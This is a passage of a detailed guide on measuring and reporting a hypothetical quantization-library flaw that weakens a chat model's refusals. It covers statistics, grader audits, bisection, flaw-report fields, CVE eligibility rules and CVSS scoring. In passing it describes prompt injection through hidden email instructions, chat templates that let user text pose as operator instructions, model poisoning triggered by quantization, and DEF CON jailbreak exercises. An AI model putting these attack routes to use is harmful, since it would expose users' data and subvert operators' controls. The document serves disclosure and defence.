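A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 7.1 to 12.9 points. Treating the two sets of answers as independent would give 6.5 to 13.5. Miller recommends the paired calculation because it makes the estimate more precise without requiring more data, provided the models tend to get the same questions right or wrong.

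Kübler and colleagues use a test that looks only at the 60 disagreements. If compression did no harm, a disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 55 or more heads in 60 tosses is about 5 in a trillion. With this method, they detected accuracy losses as small as 0.3 points, though on more than 20,000 benchmark questions.

Both calculations assume that the requests are independent. If the 500 were 100 requests in five wordings each, the interval would be too narrow, because answers within a group tend to agree. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error about three times as large on one reading test. The reporter should either remove near-duplicates or calculate the standard error from whole groups.

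### Random variation and small drops

A model's answers can change even when the tool hasn't. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes the token the model produces. Kübler and colleagues reran an unmodified 8-billion-weight Llama model with the same command, and the score changed on 1.3% of questions. With a different engine or different hardware, it changed on 2.4% to 2.8%. The changes went in both directions, and overall accuracy moved by less than 0.15 points.

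Refusals can vary more. Larsen found that 5% to 12% of prompts changed outcome between runs at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. Some of that variation came from the AI grader. In Kaya's tests, the grader's label differed between the original and the 8-bit copy on 3% to 10% of prompts, though the overall rates barely changed. A list of prompts that the original refuses and the copy answers is therefore weak evidence unless the reporter also counts the prompts that the original answers and the copy refuses.

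The simplest way to measure this is to run the original twice. Suppose the second run changes 14 of the 500 outcomes, 8 from refusal to answer and 6 from answer to refusal. The net change is 0.4 points, far less than the 10-point drop in the compressed copy. Repeating every prompt several times also helps, because it averages out the randomness in the answers. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference a test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. More repeats cannot make up for a narrow choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) treats randomness in the answers and the choice of questions as separate sources of noise, and shows that averaging works best when combined with pairing.

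A drop of 10 points is easy to confirm. A fall from 96% to 95% needs far more data. For two independent groups of prompts, an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level requires

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.96\times0.04+0.95\times0.05)}{0.01^2}\approx 6{,}700$$

prompts in each group. Using the same prompts for both models reduces this. If 3% of prompts lost their refusal and 2% gained one, about 3,900 prompts would be enough. Few reporters have that many good test requests, yet on a service that receives a million dangerous requests, a one-point fall means 10,000 more answers. A maintainer who tries 20 prompts and sees no difference has not shown that the flaw is absent, even at 10 points, where the expected result is about 19 refusals against 17. Any finding of "no change" should come with the largest change the test could have missed.

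### Checking the grader by hand

Reporters usually have another model label each answer as a refusal or not, because few will read a thousand answers. In the study of harmful advice, Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel in a comparison if they are the same for both models. But they may differ between a model and its compressed copy. A grader that searches for stock phrases could miss some of the more varied refusals in Kadadekar's copies. If it missed one in ten, a copy that still refused 480 requests would appear to refuse 432, and that difference of 48 is almost the whole drop in the example.

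Graders make other mistakes too. Larsen found 154 prompts for which a Qwen model gave exactly the same answer in all five runs at temperature zero, but the grader labeled those answers inconsistently for 9 of the prompts. Kaya's grader counted 21% of one model's answers as harmful, while Kaya counted 38% by hand. Much of the gap came from limiting answers to 128 tokens. Many answers opened like a refusal, began to comply and then stopped at the limit, and the grader tended to count these as harmless.

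Without knowing which model had written which answer, Kaya read every pair of answers that the grader had labeled differently and a random sample of up to 25 pairs from each of the two groups where the labels agreed. In the example, that means all 60 disagreements, the 15 requests that both models answered, and 25 of the 425 that both refused. If 10 of the 55 apparent losses turned out to be refusals in unfamiliar words, the drop would shrink to 8 points. An error among the 25 would matter more, because each of those pairs represents 17 pairs in the full group. In this example, the reporter finds no errors, so the original counts stand.

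### Prompts chosen after seeing the results

A reporter who first notices a problem on 20 requests should leave those 20 out of the test. They drew attention because the copy happened to fail on them, and a fresh set will usually show a smaller effect. In Kaya's study, the 4-bit copies of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B showed changes of similar size in opposite directions on the first 200 jailbreak prompts. Llama's change held up on the 400 new prompts, while Qwen's was only 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

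Choosing which behavior to report can mislead in the same way. Kaplan first tested seven traits, saw the clearest changes in two, and then wrote new questions for those two. The reporter should likewise settle the prompts, grading rules and main comparison before the final run, and keep a dated copy of the plan. A complete log also helps. At DEF CON, the organizers' software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not misrepresent how often OLMo failed by submitting only the failures. McGregor and colleagues rejected many reports that consisted of a single successful jailbreak, because one bad answer does not show a systematic problem.

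### Finding the version that introduced it

So far the reporter has shown that the 4-bit copy refuses less than the original. That could be true of every 4-bit copy of this model, in which case version 2.4 did nothing new. To find out, the reporter makes more copies and runs the same 500 requests:

| Model | Weights per scale | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | none | 480 |
| Version 2.3, 4 bits, default | 32 | 476 |
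| Version 2.4, 4 bits, default | 128 | 430 |
| Version 2.4, 4 bits, old setting | 32 | 477 |
| Version 2.4, 8 bits | 128 | 479 |

Restoring the old setting in version 2.4 brings back nearly all the refusals, which is strong evidence that the new default is responsible. If the cause were less obvious, the reporter could search the code changes between the two releases by testing the middle one, discarding the half that cannot contain the fault, and repeating. This method, called bisection, finds one change among 200 in at most eight tests. To save time, the reporter can run only the 60 requests on which the original and the copy disagreed. The reporter should not use those requests to estimate the size of the change, because they were the ones most likely to show it.

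The maintainer will also want results from a second model, since compression moved Kaya's models in different directions. Returning to smaller blocks may not fully fix the problem. When Kaya's test supplied the start of a compliant answer, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B gave more harmful answers than the original, by an estimated 6.2 points with blocks of 64 and 4.1 points with blocks of 32.

Reading the code sometimes works better than testing. *llama-quant : correct `n_attention_wv` usage*, a code change to the widely used engine llama.cpp, corrects an error that a contributor had introduced into the quantizer. The quantizer counts certain blocks of weights to decide which should get more bits, and the faulty version used the count before it was complete. The contributor had seen no difference in any test and learned of the error only when another developer pointed it out. The change does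 not mention refusals, but it shows that a regression can get past its author's own tests.

### When the developer has published no standard

To call the drop an alignment failure, the reporter needs a standard of correct behavior, which is normally what the developer has published. McGregor and colleagues argue that if the developer has published nothing, nobody can show that the model violates its intended behavior. They had to write new documentation for OLMo before the event because participants could not tell from benchmark scores alone which uses the model was supposed to support.

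The original model can serve as the standard for judging a tooling flaw. People use a quantizer to get a smaller model that behaves like the original, so a large difference in behavior is a defect in the tool, whatever the developer intended. This standard is also fairer to the maintainer, who can be responsible for making a faithful copy but not for the model's ethics. Answering the 15 requests that the original also answered is therefore not a defect in the copy, but starting to refuse harmless requests would be. The original need not have 16-bit weights. Kübler and colleagues note that OpenAI released gpt-oss with weights already in a 4-bit format, so the 4-bit version is the reference for that model.

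This standard also needs a limit on how much a copy may differ from the original. In the study of inference optimizations, Kaplan chose the smallest difference that would matter, 0.3 on a seven-point quality scale, before running the test. A compressed model counted as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for its difference fell within that limit. A library could adopt the same rule for refusals, with a limit such as 2 points. Users would then know what to expect, and maintainers would not have to argue about each report.

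The reporter could instead use an outside list of harmful requests as the standard, but people disagree about what belongs on it. The DEF CON judges found that harm sometimes depended on why the user was asking, or on local law and custom. Larsen's results suggest that models also respond inconsistently in these areas. For the Llama model, 89% of the prompts about copyrighted material had unstable outcomes, compared with none of those about self-harm. A test of refusals should therefore concentrate on requests that almost nobody thinks a model should answer.

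A published standard can change after a report. One DEF CON participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, which its documentation seemed to allow, and that some of the advice was invented. The organizers then sensibly changed the documentation to exclude legal advice. Reporters therefore have good reason to save a dated copy of any policy they cite.

### Filling in the AI Flaw Report

In 2025, Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a standard form called the AI Flaw Report. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, outline the information it should contain. For the invented library, with invented dates and policies, the entries might be:

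| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The chat model, compressed to 4 bits with version 2.4 of the library at default settings |
| Timestamps | First noticed March 2; tests ran March 5 to 9 |
| Description | The compressed copy refuses fewer dangerous requests than the original, with no attacker involved |
| How to reproduce | Compress the model with the default settings, send the attached 500 requests to both models at the developer's recommended temperature with no system prompt, then repeat with 32 weights per scale |
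| Policies violated | The developer's usage policy, which prohibits these requests; the library's documentation, which describes its copies as close to the original |
| Tags | Refusals, quantization, default setting |
| Statistical validity | 480 refusals against 430; 55 lost and 5 gained; drop of 10 points, 95% interval 7.1 to 12.9 |

Longpre and Appel recommend the statistical entry for flaws in a model's outputs, which should describe how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. For a tooling flaw, the frequency in the original model matters as much as the frequency in the copy. The attachments need some care because a public file of successful dangerous requests and answers could help someone misuse the model. Kaya published the code, prompt identifiers and labels but withheld the harmful replies.

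The outline has an entry for the system but none specifically for the tools that produced it. A maintainer of the library would also need:

- the last good version and the first bad one, here 2.3 and 2.4, with the code change that altered the default;
- the full reference configuration, including the engine and hardware;
- the control results, here the second run of the original, the 8-bit copy and the copy with the old setting;
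- a hash of each model file, so that the maintainer can confirm that both sides are testing the same one;
- any public files that people have already made with version 2.4.

The list of public files would also help the coordination center that Longpre and Appel propose, which would pass each report to everyone affected. People who download a compressed model may not know which library produced it, so they would have no reason to read that library's release notes.

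## Deciding whether the flaw gets a CVE identifier

The reporter can now show that version 2.4 of the hypothetical quantization library made a chat model refuse 430 dangerous requests instead of 480. The reporter can next request a CVE ID, which would let security software check whether a company runs an affected version. The request may be denied, because a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) first has to decide whether a loss of refusals is a security problem.

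### The rules a CNA applies

Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules for CNAs took effect on August 25, 2026. It renumbered several rules that matter for tooling flaws, so older documents may cite the numbers from version 4.0, which the program approved in 2024. In these rules, "must" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "may" an option.

| Subject | Version 4.2.0 | Version 4.0 | Instruction to the CNA |
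|---|---|---|---|
| Security impact | 4.1.2 | 4.1.2 | Should not call something a vulnerability if it has no security impact |
| Insecure defaults | 4.1.3 | 4.1.4 | Should treat them as vulnerabilities |
| Changes by the user | 4.1.3.5 | 4.1.3 | Should not treat documented or commonly understood changes as vulnerabilities |
| Detection bypass | 4.1.6 | 4.1.7 | Should not treat it as a vulnerability, with exceptions |
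| Maliciously modified products | 4.1.8 | 4.1.9 | May treat them as vulnerabilities |
| Type of technology | 4.2.3 | 4.2.3 | Must not decide on this basis alone |
| Independent fixes | 4.2.11 | 4.2.11 | Should give separately fixable vulnerabilities separate IDs |
| Shared code | 4.2.13 | 4.2.13 | Must give products that share the vulnerable code a single ID |

Under rule 4.2.3, a CNA cannot turn the reporter away just because the product involves AI, but the flaw still has to be a vulnerability. According to the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024), presenters at an October 2024 workshop for CNAs summarized the rule change as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!"

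The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability includes exploitable weaknesses that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, as well as conditions that allow someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". The reporter's best argument for an identifier rests on the policy clause. A developer's ban on helping people build weapons is certainly a policy, and the reporter can argue that it is a security policy because the company running a public chatbot relies on refusals to enforce it against strangers, much as it relies on passwords to keep them out of its files.

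On the other hand, the examples of security impact in rule 4.1.2 are an attacker gaining access, a target becoming less available, and "another violation of security policy". A person who gets a dangerous recipe from a chatbot has not gained unauthorized access to anything. Whether the last example applies depends on the disputed question of whether a policy on content counts as a security policy. A CNA could reasonably decide either way.

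If a CNA has made a good-faith effort and still cannot decide, rule 4.4.3 recommends assigning an ID so that people can identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. This helps the reporter only if the CNA is in doubt, because a CNA confident that refusals have nothing to do with security can decline without considering the rule.

The CNA whose scope fits best gets the first chance to decide. GitHub is that CNA for projects on GitHub that no other CNA covers. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that GitHub had published more than 7,000 IDs in 2026 by August, which one of its staff believed was an annual record for any CNA. A request that depends on an argument about AI policy will therefore compete with many simpler ones.

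If the flaw is already public and the CNA declines or stays silent for 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organization that supervises a group of CNAs. If the Root decides the flaw is a vulnerability, it must have another CNA assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. While the flaw is still private, a reporter who disagrees with a finding that it is not a vulnerability must open a dispute. Since August 2026, if the CNA accepts that the vulnerability exists but chooses not to assign an ID, the reporter can ask a CNA of last resort for one without opening a dispute.

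The maintainers' opinion carries a lot of weight. Under rule 4.1.1, if they decide that their own product has a vulnerability, CNAs should agree.

### Four cases

The hypothetical quantizer meets the simpler requirements. It is a public product, the flaw first appeared in a known version, and restoring the old setting fixes it. Version 4.0 of the CNA rules recommended treating insecure defaults as vulnerabilities but didn't explain how to recognize one. Under the newer rules, a CNA should look for defaults that cause undocumented or surprising security behavior, and may excuse those that are widely known and consistently documented. If the release notes for version 2.4 of the quantizer mention smaller files but not weaker refusals, the change is surprising, but the CNA must still decide whether weaker refusals are a change in security behavior.

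The reporter could strengthen the case by testing whether the compressed model, when it runs an assistant that can read private files, obeys malicious instructions hidden in an email more often than the original does. If so, an attacker would gain access to data, which is plainly a security impact. CNAs already assign IDs for attacks of this kind. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025) lists CVE-2024-3303, a flaw that let an attacker use planted instructions to extract a private discussion from GitLab, a site for developing software. But that ID is for a flaw in the application. A CNA might tell the reporter that the assistant's developer should have limited which files the model could reach, regardless of what the quantizer did to it.

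A user who had chosen blocks of 128 weights in version 2.3 would have a weaker claim, because rule 4.1.3.5 normally excludes changes that users make themselves if the effects are documented or commonly understood. If the maintainers say they are restoring the old default to fix a vulnerability, CNAs should accept that one existed, but calling the same change a quality improvement gives CNAs no reason to do so.

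A skeptical CNA might also cite rule 4.1.6, on detection bypass. Refusal training is imperfect by nature (the original model already answered 20 of the 500 requests), and finding another way around it doesn't count as finding a vulnerability under the rule. In version 4.0, the example of an exception was a product that explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed. The new examples are a fundamentally ineffective technique and a specific vulnerability in a technique's implementation. The second suits a tooling flaw better, because the reporter can point to one faulty setting. But the quantizer damages refusals while doing another job and doesn't implement them, so a CNA may think the exception doesn't cover this flaw.

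Whether a wrong prompt template gets a CVE ID depends on who supplied it and what it breaks. If a serving engine comes with a template that omits the marker at the end of the user's message, a user might be able to write text that the model treats as the operator's instructions. That attack crosses a boundary the operator meant to enforce, so the CNA would have good grounds to assign an ID. If the template only drops a standard safety instruction, so that the model refuses less often, the reporter faces the same difficulty as with the quantizer. If the user wrote the template, it counts as a change by the user.

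Template faults also spread between products, so the CNA has to decide how many IDs to assign. If two engines copied the same faulty code from a file converter, all three products share one ID. If programmers at a third engine made the same mistake independently, that engine should get its own ID. The template fault and the quantizer default would also get separate IDs, even if both appeared in one release, because the maintainers can fix either one alone. A CNA should assign one ID when it is unsure whether two faults are independently fixable, but two IDs when it is unsure whether two products share code.

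The vLLM cache collision is the easiest of the four cases. An attacker who interferes with another user's answer harms integrity, so a CNA did not need to consider alignment to assign an ID. The only complication is that the predictable hash came from Python. Under Rule 4.2.14, if another product's function can be used safely, each product that uses it unsafely gets its own ID. vLLM's maintainers could solve the problem in their own code, so the ID belongs to vLLM.

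A CNA may choose whether to assign a CVE ID to a poisoned model file. For example, an attacker might take a popular model, train it to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase, and upload the result under a similar name. The rules let a CNA treat a product modified this way as a vulnerability. They forbid this for general-purpose malicious code, and a model built to do harm from the start may be closer to that description. In the attack by Egashira and colleagues, harmful behavior appears only after quantization. The quantizer works as intended, so any ID should be for the poisoned file, not the quantizer.

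Some malicious model files attack the computer that loads them instead of changing the model's behavior. The *Security Advisory* from HiddenLayer, an AI security company, lists a flaw in Keras, a library for building models. Keras loaded model files with a protective setting turned off, so a malicious file could run any code its creator chose. This is an ordinary vulnerability in Keras, even though the attack comes through a model file.

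Faults in private training code are unlikely to get a CVE ID, even if their effects are serious, because CNAs should not assign IDs to flaws in products that were never publicly available. This rule would cover both OpenAI's flipped reward and the code that exposed Claude's reasoning during training, although Anthropic released the models trained with that code.

### NVIDIA, OpenAI and a separate process for flaws

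NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the most detailed case for keeping model behavior out of the CVE catalog. A CVE record is useful when readers can act on it. Anyone with unrestricted access to a language model can try to extract its training data or get it to answer requests it would normally refuse, so a record for each model would only repeat that models are open to known kinds of attack. NVIDIA compares this to a website that lets attackers send their own queries to its database, where the flaw is in the website because the database is working as designed.

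NVIDIA suggests asking two questions about a proposed model CVE. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property? Is the problem specific enough to this model that an ID would help users find and fix it? NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases. It sees deliberate poisoning as a possible exception, because poisoned weights are a particular file that people can track. Even then, it often prefers supply-chain measures, such as checking where the training data came from.

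This is a strong argument about jailbreaks, but a tooling flaw is different because it affects only some versions. An ID for version 2.4 of the library would be useful in NVIDIA's sense because it would tell users which version to avoid. Whether the flaw involves a security property remains open. A quantizer is part of the software around a model, which is where NVIDIA would look for a vulnerability. But NVIDIA also treats bias, memorized data and susceptibility to attack as statistical behavior that falls outside CVE, and it could treat a ten-point drop in the refusal rate the same way.

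OpenAI (2025) applies a narrower policy as the CNA for its own products. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model safety behavior, and directs those reports to separate channels. It generally assigns IDs to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, including those that users must act to resolve, but not to problems on its own servers. It also excludes misconfigurations and assigns IDs only to exploitable, important security issues.

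There are good reasons for such a policy. Security engineers may be poor judges of whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous, and a separate safety channel can send the report to people who know the subject. When a company repairs its own server, customers have nothing to install, and a catalog full of such repairs would make it harder to find the entries that require customers to act.

But customers may still need to know about a fault after it is repaired. A business whose support chatbot ran on a faulty service for a week might want to check what the chatbot told people. The CVE Program recommends disclosing a vulnerability and giving it a CVE identifier if others need to assess its risk, and it has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. In June 2024, Microsoft began publishing CVE records for cloud vulnerabilities that need no action from users, and Google followed,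 according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2024).

OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks does not clearly conflict with the rule against refusing a flaw just because it involves AI, since OpenAI excludes jailbreaks for the kind of effect they have, not for the technology. Its treatment of server problems comes closer to a conflict, because a CNA also must not decide based on cloud technology alone. The word "generally" leaves OpenAI room for exceptions.

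If a bug in OpenAI's servers removed some of a model's refusals, the company would have at least two reasons under the policy not to assign a CVE ID, and a third if a wrong setting caused the bug. The same bug in an independent serving engine would go to another CNA under the general rules. Whether a flaw gets a CVE ID can therefore depend on where the software runs, even when users experience the same change.

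Cattell and colleagues propose a parallel system, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, with its own catalog, Common Flaws and Exposures, and an adjudication process to decide which reports are valid. Its main advantage is that people could report a flaw that involves no attacker or security breach, though they would need evidence that it is more than an isolated mistake. In the paper's spam filter example, a developer learns very little from one email that gets past the filter, and even thousands may only mean that the filter needs newer training data. But a simple method that reliably gets email past the filter deserves a report.

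Early CVE decisions were inconsistent. Researchers found they could copy the model behind an email filter from the security company Proofpoint by studying its scores, and that flaw received CVE-2019-20634. CERT published a note about a way to fool Cylance's malware detector, but that flaw received no CVE ID. With so few precedents, a CNA could cite whichever one supported its decision.

A separate catalog would take years to become as useful as CVE, which thousands of companies already use in their security work. It might also give CNAs an easy reason to turn away any report that mentions a model's behavior. Cattell wrote in AI Village's note *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that the paper had not discussed the drawbacks of the process mostly because nobody had tested it. The DEF CON event described earlier, which the note is connected with, tested part of the process.

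None of these approaches has an obvious place for the quantizer flaw. The infrastructure bugs that Cattell and colleagues would send to a component's CNA are security vulnerabilities independent of the model's performance, while the quantizer flaw affects only performance. Their flaw process fits better, but it uses the developer's intent for the model as its standard, and the developer's own weights still behave as intended. The people who can fix the problem maintain a library, which has no model card. A CNA may therefore send the reporter to the developer's safety team, which may reply that the bug is in someone else's code.

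### The CVE Program's unfinished guidance

The CVE Program has been trying to draw this boundary since at least August 2024, when its AI working group was collecting examples that CNAs had found difficult (CVE Program, 2024). The group regarded vulnerabilities in AI tools as familiar. Memory errors are familiar, but a tool that changes a model's behavior is less so.

In December 2024, a CVE Program board member warned that outside organizations might set the scope of AI-related CVEs if the program did not. The working group surveyed its members on which cases deserved an ID, and *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) describes the results as "surprisingly mixed". If specialists disagree about examples chosen for discussion, two CNAs could easily disagree about whether a flaw in the same quantizer deserves an ID.

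The board decided to start with a blog post so that formal guidance would not surprise the community, according to the CVE Program's minutes for January 8, 2025. The post, *CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities*, went live on February 18 (CVE Program, 2025). By March, the group had received very little direct feedback, though the wider response was positive, according to that month's minutes. The group had also begun to discuss backdoors in models and "model scheming", which the minutes equate with unintended behavior. This is the closest the group's recorded topics come to alignment failures.

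The group also started a playbook for deciding which AI-related problems should get CVE IDs. The CVE Program (2025) planned to review the first draft on May 12, along with a proposal to add AI tags to CVE records, but a later schedule had the first draft due by July 7. The board discussed a draft on October 1, 2025. According to the CVE Program, the draft focused on prompt injection and on bugs in the code that loads model files, and the group stressed that most problems arise in applications, not in the models. Board members had not decided whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post, and the CVE Program does not appear to have published it since.

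In 2026, the program's public work on AI turned toward the bugs that AI finds in other software. More than 700 people registered for a forum on the subject in July. The CVE Program (2026) reports that participants described large numbers of duplicate, mistaken and sometimes invented findings. The speakers wanted short reports with reproducible evidence and, where possible, a proposed fix. Someone reporting lost refusals should expect maintainers to be just as impatient. The comparison between versions 2.3 and 2.4 will probably persuade a maintainer sooner than a long argument about alignment.

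The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which leading AI companies can become CNAs for vulnerabilities they discover. They must have a human validate each finding, and they should not assign an ID if the vulnerable setup is unsupported or has no meaningful real-world security relevance. The quantizer's setup would pass this test because ordinary users run the default settings, but its security relevance would be a problem.

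### A weakness type with no clear examples

A CVE record also has to state the type or cause of the vulnerability, preferably with an entry from the CWE catalog. The most relevant entry seems to be MITRE's *CWE-1434*, "Insecure Setting of Generative AI/ML Model Inference Parameters". It applies to a product whose model settings, such as temperature, produce an unacceptably high rate of wrong or unexpected outputs. MITRE added it in September 2025, in version 4.18 of the catalog.

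MITRE's example is a coding assistant set to a temperature of 1.5 instead of the default of 1. At the higher setting, the model is more likely to recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker who predicts one of the invented names can publish a malicious package under it, and a user who runs the assistant's code will download it. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduces the risk without removing it, so MITRE also recommends checking that each package exists and comes from a trusted source.

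In this example, a bad setting becomes a security problem because an attacker can exploit the wrong answers. MITRE says more generally that unusual output introduces a vulnerability if a security-critical decision depends on it. Matching a CWE entry therefore does not prove that a flaw deserves a CVE ID. MITRE also does not define an "unacceptably high" rate, so someone still has to set a limit, as they do for the difference between a compressed model and its original.

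A note in the entry warns that people may be under-reporting this weakness, because CVE records had no clear examples as of version 4.18. The note was still there in version 5.0 in October 2026. MITRE suggests that reporters may describe the damage, such as malicious code running on a user's machine, without tracing it to a setting. They may also lack access to the source code and configuration. Another possible reason is that CNAs reject such reports when they see no attacker, though the absence of examples does not show how often that happens.

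CWE-1434 is an imperfect match for the quantizer because the block size takes effect when someone compresses the model, not when the model answers. CWE-440, "Expected Behavior Violation", is one of CWE-1434's parent entries and describes the flaw better. CWE-1427 is a good match for the template that confuses user text with operator instructions, and the GitLab record already uses it.

MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, a category from April 2026, has only four entries. MITRE explains that it is still difficult to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible. It also notes that CWE mostly describes weaknesses as insecure behavior, whether it comes from code, configuration or data. People who report tooling flaws therefore do not have to prove that the fault lies in code alone, although the behavior still has to be insecure.

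### AI-related flaws already in the catalog

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) measured how much of the CVE catalog concerns AI by having a group of AI agents classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. The agents followed an actor-critic pattern, in which one part of the system proposes an answer and another criticizes it. The system sorted the records into three groups, then matched the attacks on AI to a NIST list of attack types.

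| Group | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Attacks aimed at AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |
| Unrelated to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |

CNAs had assigned CVE identifiers to about twice as many conventional bugs in AI software as attacks on AI. Records of attacks on AI became more common from 2024, but some of NIST's attack types remained rare. Maugeri called for more research on those types and for more detailed CVE records.

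The smaller percentages need some caution, because wrongly labeling just 0.5% of the unrelated records as attacks on AI would have produced about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the whole group. Maugeri recommended that later studies also use the full advisories and CWE entries, because a CVE record is often too brief to show what happened.

The study's groups also don't clearly cover a tool that weakens a model without an attacker. An agent might group such a flaw with the conventional bugs because it is in a library, or with the attacks because it affects a model's answers. Published records exclude reports that CNAs turned down, so the low share of AI entries does not show that behavioral flaws in tooling are rare.

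### Other identifiers

A project's maintainers can publish a security advisory on GitHub even if the flaw has no CVE ID, so the reporter doesn't have to wait for a CNA. GitHub gives each advisory its own ID, which begins with GHSA. This is probably the best place to start for the invented library, because the maintainers know the code, can list version 2.4 as affected, and can request a CVE ID through the same system. GitHub's reviewers still decide whether to add an advisory to the shared database that GitHub uses for automatic alerts.

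OSV, a database and data format that Google started for open-source software, lists affected package versions in a form that programs can check. It collects most of its entries from other databases, including GitHub's, so an advisory published on GitHub may reach OSV without more work from the reporter. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, accepts failures of ethics and performance as well as security, so the reporter could describe the lost refusals there without presenting them as a security breach.

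| Record | Who decides | Advantage for the quantizer flaw | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE ID | A CNA | Security teams and scanners already use it | The CNA may find no security impact |
| GitHub advisory | The maintainers, then GitHub's reviewers for the shared database | Names the faulty version next to the code | The maintainers may decline to publish |
| OSV entry | The database that supplies it | Programs can check package versions against it | Usually depends on an advisory elsewhere |
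| AVID entry | AVID's editors | Accepts harmful behavior without an attacker | Ordinary update tools are unlikely to check it |

GCVE is another, decentralized system in which participating organizations issue numbers from their own ranges. It gives existing CVE records a matching number, so the GitLab flaw is also GCVE-0-2024-3303. An organization in GCVE could number a flaw that a CNA had refused, but readers would have to judge that organization's standards for themselves.

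Some finders publish their own lists. HiddenLayer's includes security issues that have no CVE ID, so that users of small projects can still learn about them. A list like this can give people a stable page to cite for a flaw with no attacker, but a company that scans only for CVE IDs will miss it.

Readers may count one flaw as several if it is listed in more than one system, so each entry should link to the others and describe the affected versions the same way. If a CNA refuses an ID, the GitHub advisory remains valid, and the maintainers can ask again if someone later shows that the weakened model gives an attacker access to private data. They should not claim such an attack before someone has demonstrated it. Someone may dispute a CVE record that exaggerates the danger, and the CNA can later reject the ID, leaving users with a public record that there was no vulnerability.

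## Scoring severity

If a CNA accepts the quantizer flaw, an analyst then has to score it. CVSS 3.1, the version analysts have used most, gives the flaw 0.0, 5.3 or 7.5, depending on how the analyst rates its impact on integrity. The calculation does not include the refusal rate.

### The formula and the quantizer

FIRST, the US nonprofit that owns CVSS, publishes the formula. An analyst chooses a value for each of eight metrics, and most of the values stand for fixed numbers:

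| Metric | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close must the attacker be? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Does success depend on conditions the attacker cannot control? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Must someone else do something first? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
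| Confidentiality, integrity and availability (C, I, A) | How badly does each one suffer? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The eighth metric, scope (S), records whether the damage crosses a security boundary, as when a program escapes from a virtual machine. If it doesn't, the calculation is:

$$\text{Exploitability}=8.22\times AV\times AC\times PR\times UI$$

$$\text{Impact}=6.42\times\left[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\right]$$

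The score is the sum of the two, with a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero, so is the score.

Suppose a company runs the compressed model as a public chatbot. Anyone on the internet can send it a dangerous request without special conditions, an account or another person's help. In CVSS notation, that is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U. The flaw leaks no data and the chatbot stays online, so confidentiality and availability are both "none". Exploitability is then

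$$8.22\times0.85\times0.77\times0.85\times0.85\approx3.887$$

and the rest depends on integrity:

| Integrity impact | Impact | Impact plus exploitability | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | not added | 0.0 | None |
| Low | 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.412 | 5.299 | 5.3 | Medium |
| High | 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595 | 7.482 | 7.5 | High |

An analyst could defend any of the three integrity ratings. FIRST describes integrity as the trustworthiness and veracity of information. No attacker has altered any information here, which suggests "none". "Low" covers limited changes to data, or changes whose consequences the attacker does not control, and is probably the closest fit. "High" covers small changes with a direct, serious consequence, so an analyst thinking of a weapons recipe might choose it. A quantizer that removed 1% of the model's refusals and one that removed 60% could both score 5.3.

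According to *Vulnerability Metrics*, the US National Vulnerability Database does not score flaws that have no impact, because a flaw with no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability should not have a CVE record. By that reasoning, a CNA that has assigned a CVE ID has already ruled out a score of 0.0.

The other answers are open to argument too. A library can be used in many products, and FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) tells analysts to score the reasonable worst case and write down their assumptions. For a quantizer, a public chatbot seems a fair worst case. Anyone scoring a particular product should recalculate. For a desktop app whose user has to download the compressed file first, an analyst might choose a local attack vector and required user interaction. This lowers exploitability to 1.835 and, if integrity impact is low, the score to 3.3. An app that still compresses models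 with the old block size would score 0.

The difference between 5.3 and 3.3 can matter to a business. As FIRST notes, the payment card industry's security standard requires merchants to show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or higher.

### Exploitability without an attacker

The exploitability metrics estimate how much work an attack takes and how many attackers could do it. A network attack vector raises the score because more people can reach the target. The quantizer flaw doesn't require an attack. The person asking the dangerous question may mean harm, but may also be curious or in distress, and is often the one who gets hurt.

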